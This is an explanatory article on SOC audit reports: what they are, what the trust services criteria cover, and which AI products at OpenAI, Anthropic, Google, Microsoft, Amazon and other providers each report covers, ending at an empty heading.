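# What SOC reports from major AI providers disclose and leave out

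## What a SOC report is

A System and Organization Controls (SOC) report is an accountant's report on the controls at a company that provides services to others. A control is a rule, routine or technical measure that lowers a risk. For example, a company may require a second engineer to approve every change to a live system. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced SOC reports in 2011 and writes the standards and criteria for them. Most readers are businesses that have handed data or work to an outside supplier, such as a cloud host, a payroll processor or a provider of AI models. *Explaining the 3 faces of SOC*, by the accountant Bourke (2016), links the demand for SOC reports to the spread of cloud computing. It adds that a customer who obtains a report learns something about a risk but stays responsible for it.

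### Who does what

The provider and an independent accounting firm, known as the service auditor, each write part of the report. The provider supplies a description of the system being examined and an assertion by its management that the description is accurate and the controls are sound. The auditor gathers evidence and gives an opinion on the description and the controls.

METR, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI systems, has published its full *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) on its website. According to the auditor's letter in the report, METR is responsible for the completeness and accuracy of the description, for selecting the criteria and for identifying the risks, while the auditor is responsible for the opinion. The provider therefore decides what the description includes, and the auditor's opinion doesn't cover any product the provider leaves out.

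The auditor aims at "reasonable assurance", which CAQ (2022), the Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for American audit firms, defines as a high but not absolute level. In *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, an April 2026 Journal of Accountancy podcast interview, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki equates it with the assurance from an audit of financial statements. Auditors also include standard warnings in their letters that people make mistakes and get round controls, and that a control that is adequate today may become inadequate later.

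All of this depends on the auditor having done the work. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) describes practitioners' complaints about software vendors that promise reports within weeks or even hours. One practitioner, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman, described reports that are identical except for the client's logo. The AICPA is looking into anonymous allegations about one such vendor, according to a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page. Pawlicki thinks most reports come from credible firms, but readers have reason to check who signed them.

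### SOC 1, SOC 2 and SOC 3

The numbers mark different purposes and readers. They are not grades.

A SOC 1 report covers a provider's controls that could affect its customers' financial reporting. A company that outsources its payroll needs one because errors at the payroll processor would end up in the company's accounts. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists the intended readers as the provider's management, its customers and the auditors of those customers' financial statements.

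A SOC 2 report covers how the provider protects information and keeps its systems working. People usually mean this report when they say "a SOC report", and it is the one that matters most to a buyer of AI services. It is detailed, and the auditor restricts its use to readers who know enough to interpret it.

A SOC 3 report covers the same subject as a SOC 2 report and uses the same criteria, but anyone may read it. It contains the auditor's opinion and a shorter description of the system, without the list of tests and their results. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes the SOC 3 report on its *SOC* page as a publicly available summary of the SOC 2 report. AWS issues its SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports twice a year and its SOC 1 report every quarter, and each covers the preceding twelve months.

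SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports also come in two types, written as Type 1 and Type 2 or Type I and Type II. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, and lists the tests and results. METR's report is a Type 1 as of August 1, 2025. Its auditor found that the controls were suitably designed to meet METR's commitments if they operated effectively, but gave no opinion on whether they did.

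For comparison, QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2026) is a Type 2 report from a materials-software company, covering March 1, 2025 to February 28, 2026. Its auditor tested the company's controls in operation, so the opinion did not need that "if". Even a new report describes past controls. QuesTek's auditor signed on June 11, 2026, more than three months after the period ended, and METR's auditor signed four and a half months after the date examined.

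### The trust services criteria

In a SOC 2 or SOC 3 examination, the auditor measures the controls against the trust services criteria, which the AICPA groups into five categories. The definitions below condense those in the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020).

| Category | What the controls are for | Criteria that apply |
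|---|---|---|
| Security | Protecting information and systems against unauthorized access, disclosure and damage | Common criteria |
| Availability | Keeping information and systems accessible for use | Common criteria and the A series |
| Processing integrity | Making processing complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized | Common criteria and the PI series |
| Confidentiality | Protecting information designated as confidential, from collection to disposal | Common criteria and the C series |
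| Privacy | Handling personal information properly, from collection to disposal | Common criteria and the P series |

The common criteria cover board oversight, risk assessment, system access, software changes and incident response. They make up all of the security category and part of every other category, which is why security is the usual base of a SOC 2 report.

The provider decides which categories to add to security. METR and QuesTek chose security alone. AWS adds availability, confidentiality and privacy. Microsoft's cloud platform Azure adds availability, confidentiality and processing integrity, according to Microsoft's *SOC 2 Type 2 overview*. All the criteria in a chosen category normally apply, but a provider may omit one that does not fit. For example, a company that never collects personal information directly from individuals can omit the privacy criterion on collecting it.

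The availability and privacy categories are narrower than their names suggest. Availability sets no minimum level of performance, so a provider that promises customers 95 percent uptime and one that promises 99.99 percent can both satisfy it. Privacy covers only personal information, while confidentiality covers any information the provider has to restrict to a defined group, including trade secrets.

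The AICPA lists "points of focus" under each criterion as guidance. These are characteristics that a company and its auditor may consider, but a company need not meet every one. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) explains that the AICPA's 2022 revision changed only these points, not the criteria themselves. Recent reports therefore still cite criteria dated 2017.

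Many of the criteria end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". The AICPA explains that in a SOC 2 examination, those objectives are the provider's service commitments and system requirements. Service commitments are the promises a provider makes to customers in contracts, service-level agreements or public statements such as a privacy notice. System requirements describe how the system must function for the provider to keep those promises and follow the relevant laws and industry guidelines. The AICPA supplies the criteria, but the provider's own promises help determine what it must do to meet them, so a provider that promises little has less to prove.

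### The parts of a SOC 2 report

METR's and QuesTek's reports share the same order:

1. **The service auditor's report.** A letter of a few pages with the scope, the duties of each side, the opinion and the restriction on use.
2. **Management's assertion.** The provider's signed confirmation, in wording close to that of the opinion.
3. **The system description.** The services, infrastructure, software, people, data and procedures in scope, along with the main service commitments.
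4. **Criteria and controls.** Each criterion with the controls that the provider has set against it. In a Type 2 report the auditor's tests and their results stand here as well.
5. **Other information.** An optional part from the provider, which the auditor has not examined. QuesTek uses it to respond to the failures that its auditor found.

Other reports may look different because the AICPA prescribes no format for the system description, as it notes on the page for its *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023). Microsoft, for example, tells readers of the Azure report to look near the end for management's responses. The fourth part of QuesTek's report, which contains the test results, takes up about 80 of roughly 108 pages. A SOC 3 report has no equivalent of this part.

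The description also identifies subservice organizations, which are suppliers, such as cloud hosts, whose controls the provider needs to keep its own commitments. The provider can include a supplier's controls in the examination or carve them out. METR carves out AWS and assumes in its report that AWS guards the data centres and destroys old hardware. METR's auditor did not check either assumption. METR's management says that it reviews AWS's own SOC 2 report every year, so the assurance depends on a chain of separate reports.

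Complementary user entity controls are controls that a provider assumes its customers have in place, such as closing the accounts of their own departing staff. QuesTek's auditor made its opinion conditional on such controls. METR states that its system needs none.

### Opinions and exceptions

An unqualified, or clean, opinion means that the auditor concluded that the description and the controls meet the criteria "in all material respects". In a qualified opinion, the auditor reaches the same conclusion except for some stated matter. An adverse opinion means that the auditor found the criteria unmet, and a disclaimer means that the auditor could not form an opinion. These terms come from financial auditing, where the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, defines them in *AS 3105*.

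An exception is a case in which the auditor's test found that a control did not work as described. An auditor can note exceptions and still give an unqualified (clean) opinion, as QuesTek's auditor did, because the phrase "in all material respects" allows for failures that the auditor considers minor. Someone who reads only the opinion will not learn of the exceptions.

A small invented example connects these pieces. Pennant sells a customer-service chatbot to online shops.

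- **Commitment.** Pennant's contract says that only staff who need shoppers' conversations for their work can open them. (Real contracts contain similar promises. In the security measures for its services agreement, OpenAI (2024) undertakes to have procedures for promptly revoking access when employees leave.)
- **Criterion.** One of the common criteria, numbered CC6.2, requires a company to remove a user's credentials once that person's access is no longer authorized.
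- **Control.** Pennant closes the account of every departing employee within three days, the same limit that METR sets for itself.
- **Test.** Forty people left Pennant during the year. The auditor picks twenty of them and compares each leaving date with the date on which the account closed. Nineteen accounts closed in time. One stayed open for eleven days.
- **Opinion.** The late account is an exception. The auditor learns that nobody used it and that Pennant's quarterly review of access caught it, judges the lapse immaterial and gives an unqualified opinion.

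If nine of the twenty accounts had stayed open for weeks and no other control had compensated, the auditor might well have qualified the opinion. In a Type 1 examination, the auditor would have assessed only whether a three-day rule was adequate to meet the promise, without sampling the people who left that year. A shop that read Pennant's SOC 3 report would see the clean opinion but not the eleven days.

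### Why "SOC 2 certified" is a misnomer

Companies often write about SOC 2 as if it were a certificate. In the same document, OpenAI promises yearly reviews by an external auditor, including "SOC 2 Type II certification audits". METR's *Our approach to security* (2026) refers to the nonprofit's "SOC 2 Type I certification". Goodfire's *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* similarly describes the AI company as "compliant", although the Journal of Accountancy notes that SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance".

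Pawlicki writes that "SOC 2 is not a certification." A certification body checks an organization against a set standard and issues a certificate if it passes. A SOC 2 examination is an attestation, meaning a licensed accountant signs an opinion on one particular description, for one date or period, under the categories the provider selected. *Position your organization as a trusted partner with SOC 2*, from the British standards body BSI, draws the same contrast between a certificate and an accountant's personal attestation.

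Pennant might have its chatbot examined for security alone while a competitor has every product examined under all five categories, and both could be described as "SOC 2 certified". A company whose auditor gave an adverse opinion could also be described this way, since it too has a SOC 2 report. Pawlicki objects to certification badges because they imply that every company has done the same thing. Customers can learn from OpenAI's wording that an outside auditor examines the company every year, but they need the report itself to learn which products the auditor examined, under which categories, over what period and with what result.

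## Which products OpenAI's, Anthropic's and other developers' reports cover

AI developers sell the same models in several forms, and a SOC 2 report may cover only some of those forms. In *Trust Portal compliance certifications*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a customer asks whether every certification on the company's compliance site applies to every product, particularly the API. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers.

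The system description inside a SOC report specifies which products the report covers. Developers restrict who may read the report, so an outsider has to start from their product lists, help articles and contracts. The details that matter are the exact product and type of account, the trust services categories, the period, and the auditor's name. OpenAI publishes all but the auditor's name. Other developers publish less on the pages discussed below, and some of those pages show only that a report exists.

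Suppose Pennant, the invented chatbot company from the previous section, builds its chatbot on OpenAI's API. Its support staff draft replies in ChatGPT Business, and one engineer pastes shoppers' conversations into a personal ChatGPT account. OpenAI receives Pennant's data in all three cases, but Pennant has to check separately whether OpenAI's SOC reports cover each product.

### OpenAI's product list

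OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a matrix dated July 28, shows whether each of eight enterprise products is in scope for SOC 2 Type 2 and two international standards, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy. OpenAI counts a product as in scope when the controls assessed under a framework cover that product.

| Product | What it is | SOC 2 Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
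| ChatGPT Enterprise | ChatGPT connected to a company's data | Yes |
| ChatGPT for Education | ChatGPT for a whole campus | Yes |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare | A workspace for healthcare organizations | Yes |
| ChatGPT for Teachers | A workspace for schoolteachers and school leaders | Yes |
| API Platform | Access to models for developers' own applications | Yes |
| Codex | An assistant for work and code | Yes |
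| ChatGPT Business | A shared workspace with administrator controls | Yes, judging by a second OpenAI page |
| OpenAI Presence | A managed platform for voice and chat agents | Check the live matrix |

In its matrix, OpenAI marks the first six products for all three frameworks. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence have two marks each, but a plain-text copy loses the columns that show which two frameworks those are, so anyone who keeps the page as evidence should save an image of it.

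OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists ChatGPT Business among the products whose infrastructure an outside auditor has evaluated, and describes the company's SOC 2 examination as covering the API and "ChatGPT business product services". One of the two marks is therefore very probably for SOC 2. The page does not mention Presence, so a Presence customer would have to check the column itself or ask OpenAI.

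The matrix has no row for any consumer plan. OpenAI explains that a blank cell means "not in scope or not applicable", but it doesn't explain missing rows. Consumer accounts may share infrastructure with the business products, so the missing rows don't show that those accounts run on unexamined systems. Still, Pennant has no public basis for citing the SOC 2 report to justify its engineer's personal account. OpenAI makes a similar distinction on its security page, where it promises encryption to both individuals and businesses but mentions testing "validated by independent auditors" only to businesses.

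OpenAI lists Codex in a single row of its matrix without specifying a plan. A company whose developers sign in to Codex with both business and personal accounts can't tell from the matrix whether the mark applies to both types.

A separate table for government customers lists two products, ChatGPT FedRAMP and OpenAI API FedRAMP. The table covers FedRAMP, the US federal program for approving cloud services, and TX-RAMP, its Texas counterpart, but has no SOC 2 column. OpenAI describes ChatGPT FedRAMP as a version of ChatGPT Enterprise, which does have a SOC 2 mark. An agency would need to ask whether that mark also applies to ChatGPT FedRAMP, because a government version may run on separate systems that the SOC 2 auditor never examined.

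### OpenAI's categories and periods

Notices on OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, its site for compliance documents, give the outline of its two most recent reports.

| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 1 to June 30, 2025 | July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026 |
| Categories | Security, availability, confidentiality and privacy | The same four |
| Products | API Platform, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and ChatGPT Team | Those marked in the matrix |

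Salesforce's site supports the first set of dates. Salesforce shares OpenAI's report with readers who accept confidentiality terms, and its *SOC 2 Report* page lists a document with the same start and end dates in 2025.

The second period begins the day after the first ends, so the two reports together cover eighteen months without a break. The second period is also twice as long, which gives auditors more chance to test controls that operate rarely. An auditor testing a yearly recovery exercise, for example, may find that none took place in a six-month period. Neither report covers the time since June 30, 2026. For those months, a customer can ask for a bridge letter, the provider's own unaudited statement about the time since the last report's period ended.

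The four categories do not include processing integrity, so OpenAI's auditor gave no opinion on it. OpenAI does not name the auditor in the notices or on its security page, where it refers only to an independent third party.

The list of products has grown from four to as many as eight. A product added late in the period may have been tested for only a few months, and the matrix does not show when each product was added. Product names have also changed. ChatGPT Team is listed in the 2025 notice but not in the 2026 matrix, and the reverse is true of ChatGPT Business. A customer whose contract uses an older name should ask OpenAI which current product it corresponds to.

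### Looser wording on OpenAI's other pages

In mid-November 2026, the introduction to the portal still contained a much broader statement: "Our products are covered in our SOC 2 Type 2 report". It is safest to read this as referring only to products with a SOC 2 mark in the matrix, because OpenAI directs readers of the 2026 report to the matrix for the products in scope. The matrix does not show that free accounts are covered, although someone with a free account could reasonably think the statement included them, since OpenAI addresses the portal to users of its "ChatGPT services", with Enterprise and Edu as examples.

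OpenAI's pages also differ in smaller ways. The security page lists ISO 27001 and 27701 certifications for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, but the matrix also has ISO marks for Codex, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Teachers. OpenAI says in one paragraph of the security page that an auditor evaluated its infrastructure for "security and confidentiality", but lists all four categories further down. These differences seem to come from updating pages at different times. Where the pages conflict, a dated list of individual products is better evidence than a general paragraph, and the report itself is better than either.

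OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* states that the company's data protection practices "align with" the SOC 2 criteria. A company can say that without hiring an auditor to examine its practices. OpenAI has hired one, but the evidence for that is in the portal's notices, which give the report type and dates.

The security page also lists STAR, a public registry of cloud providers' security run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. OpenAI writes that the registry "evaluated" its business products and API. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) classes the entry as Level 1, a self-assessment in which OpenAI answered yes-or-no questions about its controls. The answers may help a buyer prepare questions, but no auditor tested them for that listing.

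### Anthropic's commercial and consumer products

Anthropic's help article about its certifications lists "SOC 2 Type I & Type II" and applies only to commercial products "such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API". It refers users of Anthropic's consumer plans (Claude Free, Pro, Max and Ultra) to a different article.

Anthropic groups Claude Code, its programming assistant, with its consumer products when someone uses it through a consumer plan. If two engineers used it on the same code, one through a consumer plan and the other through a commercial account, only the second could point to this list of credentials. A company checking its own exposure would therefore learn more from the types of account its employees use than from the names of the products.

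The words "such as" leave the list of commercial products open. A state government document is more specific. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), dated April 9, 2026, describes two Anthropic services:

- **Claude for Enterprise**, which people use through a browser, a desktop application or Claude Code. Anthropic hosts it in a production environment that the document describes as "SOC 2 Type II–assessed".
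- **The Claude Developer Platform**, which is the API together with a console for managing keys and monitoring use. All of its processing takes place in the same environment.

This is good but indirect evidence that an auditor has examined the systems both services run on. It is indirect because Texas was certifying the services under its own program, and the reference to SOC 2 comes from a short service description. The certificate runs until April 2029, but that doesn't affect how long any SOC 2 report stays current.

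Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), part of its commercial terms, commits the company to yearly assessments by external auditors. Anthropic also promises to provide reports that apply to the customer's services, such as a SOC 2 report, "to the extent available". Neither the addendum nor the help article identifies the categories, the period or the auditor. Anthropic refers customers to its trust portal for the reports themselves.

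Consultants who advise companies on using Claude disagree about which categories Anthropic's report covers. *What Certifications Anthropic Holds*, by the ClaudeImplementation Team, lists four: security, availability, confidentiality and processing integrity. Filipsson (2025) describes the report as validating all five, including privacy. At least one account must be wrong about any given report, and an outsider would need the report itself or a statement from Anthropic to settle the question.

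Because the lists differ, a buyer who copied either one into a risk assessment could be recording an opinion that no auditor gave, for example on whether processing is complete and accurate. The first consultancy's advice to check the categories in the report is more useful than its list.

Filipsson also says, under confidentiality, that Anthropic does not train future models on customers' prompts. A reader would have to find that promise among the report's service commitments, along with the supporting controls and tests, before assuming the auditor had checked it.

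*What Certifications Anthropic Holds* also points out that a report on an API does not cover the application a customer builds with it. This applies to every developer. If Pennant's chatbot ran on Claude, Anthropic's report could support a claim about Anthropic's systems, but Pennant would still be responsible for its own user accounts, data pipelines and any checks on the chatbot's answers. A shop that buys the chatbot needs Pennant's report for those. If Pennant bought the model through a cloud platform instead, Pennant would also need to look at the cloud company's report.

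### Cohere, xAI, Mistral and Meta

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, ties SOC 2 to one way of using its models. In *Industry-leading AI security and data protection*, Cohere calls its API platform "SOC 2 Type II compliant". Customers can also run Cohere's models on their own infrastructure or use them through another company's cloud, and in both cases Cohere has no access to the customer's infrastructure or data. For models used through another company's cloud, Cohere refers to that company's certifications. A bank that runs a Cohere model in its own data centre therefore learns little from Cohere's report about the machines that hold its data, because the bank operates them.

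Cohere also states on its trust center that it undergoes a SOC 2 Type II audit every year and supplies the report after the customer signs a confidentiality agreement. It doesn't state the period or the trust services categories that the report covers. The page lists dozens of controls under headings that include two category names, "Availability" and "Confidentiality". Because other headings, such as "Network Security" and "Communications", are not trust services categories, the headings are poor evidence of what the auditor examined.

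Cohere's trust center lists HIPAA, the US law on health information, among the company's compliance items. Further down, Cohere explains that the contract it may sign for HIPAA purposes covers only projects in which it develops a custom model for a customer. It tells enterprise customers not to submit personal health information through its hosted service. This limit has no direct bearing on SOC 2, but it is a good reason to check which products any compliance badge covers.

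xAI, the developer of the Grok models, publishes less. In xAI's *Security* (2026), part of its documentation for developers, the company answers a question about SOC 2 with "We are SOC 2 Type 2 compliant", and refers customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement to its trust center. Most of the neighboring questions concern the API, which makes the API a likely candidate for the scope, but xAI does not name a product in the answer. It gives no categories or dates for the examination either.

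The Grok website appears in the STAR registry. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) dates the entry to January 19, 2026 and shows a completed security questionnaire of the kind OpenAI submitted. The questionnaire does not establish that the SOC 2 auditor examined Grok.

*Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification?*, from the French developer Mistral, is equally short. The company says it complies with SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 and 27701, and offers its reports through a trust center. The answer does not specify which products, categories or period the reports cover. Mistral may provide these details to customers who ask, but readers can't tell from the answer alone whether a report covers a particular service.

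Meta has SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports for Meta Horizon managed services, which companies use to configure and monitor virtual-reality headsets. Meta stopped selling the product to new customers in February 2026. It is unrelated to language models, but a hurried reader who searches for "Meta SOC 2" could think the reports cover Meta's AI services.

Meta's security commitments for its Llama API, which gives developers access to its Llama models, do not mention a SOC report. *Llama API Data Commitments* describes encryption, access controls and vulnerability testing, and cites the payment card industry's standard for card data. These measures might well satisfy an auditor, but the page is Meta's own description of its controls, not an examination of them. Meta may have reports that it does not mention there.

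### Training clusters, research systems and unreleased models

Most buyers want to know about the systems that handle their data. Someone concerned about the theft of a powerful model also needs to know about the systems that hold its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Copies of the weights may exist on training clusters (the groups of computers used to train models), on researchers' systems, and wherever the developer stores models it has not released.

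None of the developers' pages discussed above lists any of these systems as within the scope of a SOC 2 report. The reports may still cover them, because a system description can be much more detailed than a web page. But the public wording suggests that the examinations center on services for customers. OpenAI's matrix lists products, and the Texas certificate refers to Anthropic's "production environment", which means the live systems that serve users rather than those engineers use for development and testing.

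Many of the measures in Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* also apply specifically to systems that handle customer data. For these systems, Anthropic promises multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at sign-in, and yearly attempts by outside experts to break in. If the service commitments in the SOC 2 report also concern customer data, there is no obvious reason for the examination to include a training cluster that holds none.

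The separation is unlikely to be complete, however. In the same addendum, Anthropic promises to run background checks on all candidates before hiring them and to install security software on all staff workstations. These controls would protect researchers' computers too, so an auditor who tested them would learn something about security across the company. A released model also has to run on production systems to answer customers, so at least one copy of its weights is probably in an environment the auditor examined. This reasoning does not apply to the copy on the training cluster or to a model that no customer can use yet.

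Anthropic (2025) describes a cybersecurity program "specifically tailored for AI model development". The company says that its models are under two-party controls, so no one can access them alone, and that it runs internal evaluations on its own infrastructure. Separately, it reports that independent assessors evaluate its cybersecurity and that it makes the resulting documents available on its trust center. It does not say that the assessors tested the measures for model development.

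ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI work. OpenAI says its management system under that standard covers its models and its consumer and business products, in the company's role as "an AI producer and AI provider". The SOC 2 scope on the same page covers only the API and business products, so the wider ISO scope doesn't mean that the SOC 2 report covers models or consumer products.

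A SOC 2 report can cover a research system if the organization chooses one. The report from METR, a nonprofit, covers its "Production Inspect Action Platform", which it uses to evaluate AI models. An AI developer could similarly commission an examination of its training clusters, based on commitments to protect model weights rather than customers' files. Anyone who obtains a developer's current report can check whether the system description mentions training infrastructure or unreleased models, and can ask the developer about them if it doesn't.

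## Which AI services the Google, Microsoft and Amazon reports cover

Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI models as part of cloud platforms that also offer services such as storage and databases. Each company commissions SOC reports on its platform, and the AI services appear in a long list of services. Google's list has nearly 200 cloud services, compared with eight products in OpenAI's matrix. A buyer who hears that Google has a SOC 2 report therefore can't tell whether it covers a particular Gemini product. The buyer has to find that product in the list, read any exclusion beside it, and check that the list dates from about the same time as the report.

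Many controls, such as background checks on staff and locks on data centres, apply to every service on a platform, so an auditor can test them once for the whole platform. A mark beside an AI service shows that it belongs to the examined system, but not how many of the auditor's samples came from it. An auditor who picked 25 software changes from across a platform might draw none from the AI service.

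### Google

Google Cloud publishes a dated scope list with columns for ISO certifications, SOC reports, the payment card standard PCI DSS and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system. A row in the list does not guarantee a SOC mark. GKE on AWS, for instance, has only an ISO mark. These are the main Gemini and agent services in the version of July 16, 2026:

| Service | SOC 1, 2 and 3 | Penetration testing |
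|---|---|---|
| Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Yes | Yes |
| Agent Search and Agent Conversation on that platform | Yes | Yes |
| Generative AI on Vertex AI | Yes | Blank |
| Gemini Enterprise (including Agentspace) | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini Code Assist | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini for Google Cloud | Yes | Blank |
| Gemini in BigQuery | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Firebase | Yes | Blank |
| Gemini app, Gemini in Workspace and Gemini Notebook (all in the Workspace table) | Yes | Yes |

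For a customer whose software calls a Gemini model through Google Cloud, the relevant row is probably Generative AI on Vertex AI. Google Cloud's *SOC 2* page lists the same service under a newer name, Generative AI on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. That name is easy to confuse with the Agent Platform itself, which has a separate row and every mark.

A blank in the last column means that Google's penetration testing report does not cover the service. Google may still test the service internally, and the blank does not affect the SOC mark, because the two reports are separate. Generative AI on Vertex AI and Gemini for Google Cloud already had blanks in August 2025, so a customer who needs test results for either should ask Google directly. Even for services with a mark, Google does not explain in the list whether its testers try to trick the models with malicious prompts.

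The August 2025 list had no rows for Gemini Enterprise, Gemini Code Assist, the Gemini app or Gemini in Workspace. Auditors may have examined some of these services earlier as parts of broader products. For an older report, the relevant list is the one from the same months, and Google links to versions going back to 2017.

Google's two pages also differ. The SOC 2 page includes CX Agent Studio and a Food Ordering AI Agent, neither of which is in the July list. Where the pages conflict, as with OpenAI's, the system description in the report determines which services are covered.

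**The consumer app and the developer API.** Google lists the Gemini app in a table of services for Google Workspace, the office suite that organizations buy, and ties the table's terms to its agreement with the customer. People can use an app of the same name with a personal Google account, but Google lists no consumer version. An employer therefore has no public basis for applying the mark to employees' personal accounts.

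Developers can also use Gemini models outside Google Cloud, through an API with a key from Google AI Studio. Neither AI Studio nor this API appears in the July list or on the SOC 2 page, though the systems behind them may overlap with examined ones. A start-up that builds a prototype with an AI Studio key and later moves it to Google Cloud goes from an unlisted service to one with a SOC mark, even if the model stays the same.

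Google issues its core SOC 2 reports every quarter. All are Type 2 reports covering twelve months, so consecutive reports overlap by nine months. The report for August 1, 2025 to July 31, 2026 was due in late September 2026, and the one for the year to October 31 is due in late December. Google issues separate reports once or twice a year for a few products, including AppSheet and Google Distributed Cloud connected, but its list of those products doesn't include any Gemini services.

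Google names Ernst & Young and Coalfire as its auditors but does not say on the page how they divide the work or which trust services categories its reports cover. It mentions all five categories only in a general definition of SOC 2. Readers can look for the covered categories in Google's SOC 3 report.

### Microsoft

A buyer of Microsoft's AI services may need either of two SOC 2 reports, one centred on Azure and the other on Office 365. The reports differ in categories and timing.

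The Azure report also covers the business software Dynamics 365, the app-building tools of Power Platform and some Microsoft 365 services. Microsoft issues it twice a year, about six weeks after the twelve-month periods ending March 31 and September 30, so the report for the year to September 30, 2026 was due in mid-November. The report's categories include processing integrity, which OpenAI and AWS leave out, but this doesn't mean the report assesses whether a model's answers are true.

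The Office 365 report covers all five categories. Microsoft commissions it once a year, for the period from October 1 to September 30. It splits the work into one report on core services and another on "microservices" because examining everything at once could cause delays. It also commissions a Type 1 examination mid-year for services launched since the last Type 2.

**Azure OpenAI and Foundry.** Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, and Foundry is its wider platform for building with models from many developers. Microsoft's two SOC 2 overviews name neither. Microsoft refers readers to Appendices A and B of *Microsoft Azure Compliance Offerings* for the exact scope. A buyer should look for the service there and then in the report, and keep a dated copy.

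There is good indirect evidence that Azure's SOC 2 report covers Azure OpenAI. Salesforce offers a document called "SOC 2 Report - Azure OpenAI", which covers April 1, 2024 to March 31, 2025. Those dates exactly match one of Azure's regular periods, so the document is probably the general Azure report under a title Salesforce chose. Salesforce provides it for evaluating Azure OpenAI, which would make little sense if the report didn't cover the service.

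Whether the Azure report covers a model in Foundry depends on the model. When Microsoft hosts a model and charges for it by use (a "serverless" deployment), Microsoft acts as the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf. It applies Azure's security commitments to these models and directs customers to the Azure compliance offerings for Foundry. This suggests that the Azure report may apply to them, but only its scope list can confirm that a given feature was included. Claude models in Foundry work differently, as the example below shows.

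**The Copilots.** Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products with different positions in the reports.

- **Microsoft 365 Copilot** works inside programs such as Word and Excel. Microsoft does not name it in the Office 365 scope table, for commercial or government customers. The commercial row does include microservices "including but not limited to" some named examples, so the missing name is not conclusive. In August 2025, a post on Microsoft's blog by georgerozo (2025), *Staying Ahead of Compliance*, mentioned Copilot's inclusion in SOC 2 Type 1 audits and a plan for Type 2 coverage in 2026.
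- **Copilot Studio**, for building custom agents, is among the services that Microsoft places under the Azure report. On a page about SOC 1 reports, Microsoft still uses the product's older name, Power Virtual Agents, so a search for the current name can miss it.
- **Security Copilot**, for security teams, has had a SOC 2 announcement since November 2024. Two customers replied to Microsoft that they could not find the report.

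If Microsoft kept to its plan for Microsoft 365 Copilot and used the usual Office 365 cycle, the first Type 2 report to include Copilot would cover some or all of the year ending September 30, 2026. Microsoft usually issues these reports a few months after the period ends, so customers may still be waiting for it in December 2026. Customers with an older report should check whether it covers Copilot.

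### Amazon

The Spring 2026 AWS reports cover 188 services from April 1, 2025 to March 31, 2026, as Bajwa, Jain and Murphy (2026) announced in *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available*. AWS names Ernst & Young as the auditor for all three report types. AWS usually issues its autumn SOC 2 report in late November, so the report for the year to September 30, 2026 should be available now or soon.

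Amazon Bedrock gives AWS customers access to models from Amazon and other developers. AWS includes Bedrock in its *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024), which covers October 2023 to September 2024, but its description of the service states that the foundation models "are not included in the design of the controls described in this SOC report". The controls concern the service that delivers the models, so a bank could use the report to assess how AWS protects Bedrock, but not to assess Claude or any other model available through it.

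Bedrock is almost certainly still in scope for AWS's SOC reports. AWS included it on its lists for C5, a German cloud-security standard, in January 2026 and for IRAP, an Australian program, in July 2026. These lists are separate from the SOC list, but it would be odd for AWS to remove Bedrock from the SOC reports alone. A buyer can confirm that Bedrock is covered by checking AWS's public SOC list or its latest SOC 3 report.

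Both of those 2026 lists exclude Amazon Bedrock Marketplace, a catalogue of additional models. A customer who chooses a model from the Marketplace should check whether the SOC list also excludes it. AWS treats every generally available feature of a listed service as in scope unless it specifically excludes the feature. AWS says auditors test new features "at the next opportunity for assessment", so a feature can count as in scope before an auditor has tested it.

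In May 2026, AWS's *Compliance validation for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* reported that the company had completed an internal assessment of AgentCore, its service for running AI agents, against SOC and other programs, and that outside auditors would test the service in their next cycles. A buyer who saw only the list of programs could mistake the company's own assessment for an auditor's.

The 2024 SOC 3 report contains other limits that are easy to miss:

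- **People outside AWS.** Amazon Augmented AI lets customers send a model's output to human reviewers. AWS excludes reviewers from the public and from outside vendors, so the report gives no assurance about how those people handle the material.
- **Parts of a product.** SageMaker, for building and training models, is in scope, but its Studio Lab is not.
- **Late arrivals.** One service, Application Recovery Controller, entered the scope on August 15, 2024, about six weeks before the twelve-month period ended.

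Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026, has its own SOC 2 report because AWS keeps it physically and logically separate from its other regions. *AWS European Sovereign Cloud receives first compliance certifications*, from heise online, describes the report as a Type 1 covering 69 services. An organization that moves an AI application there for legal reasons loses, for now, a Type 2 report's tests of controls over time. It also has to check that the AI services it uses are among the 69.

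### One model by several routes

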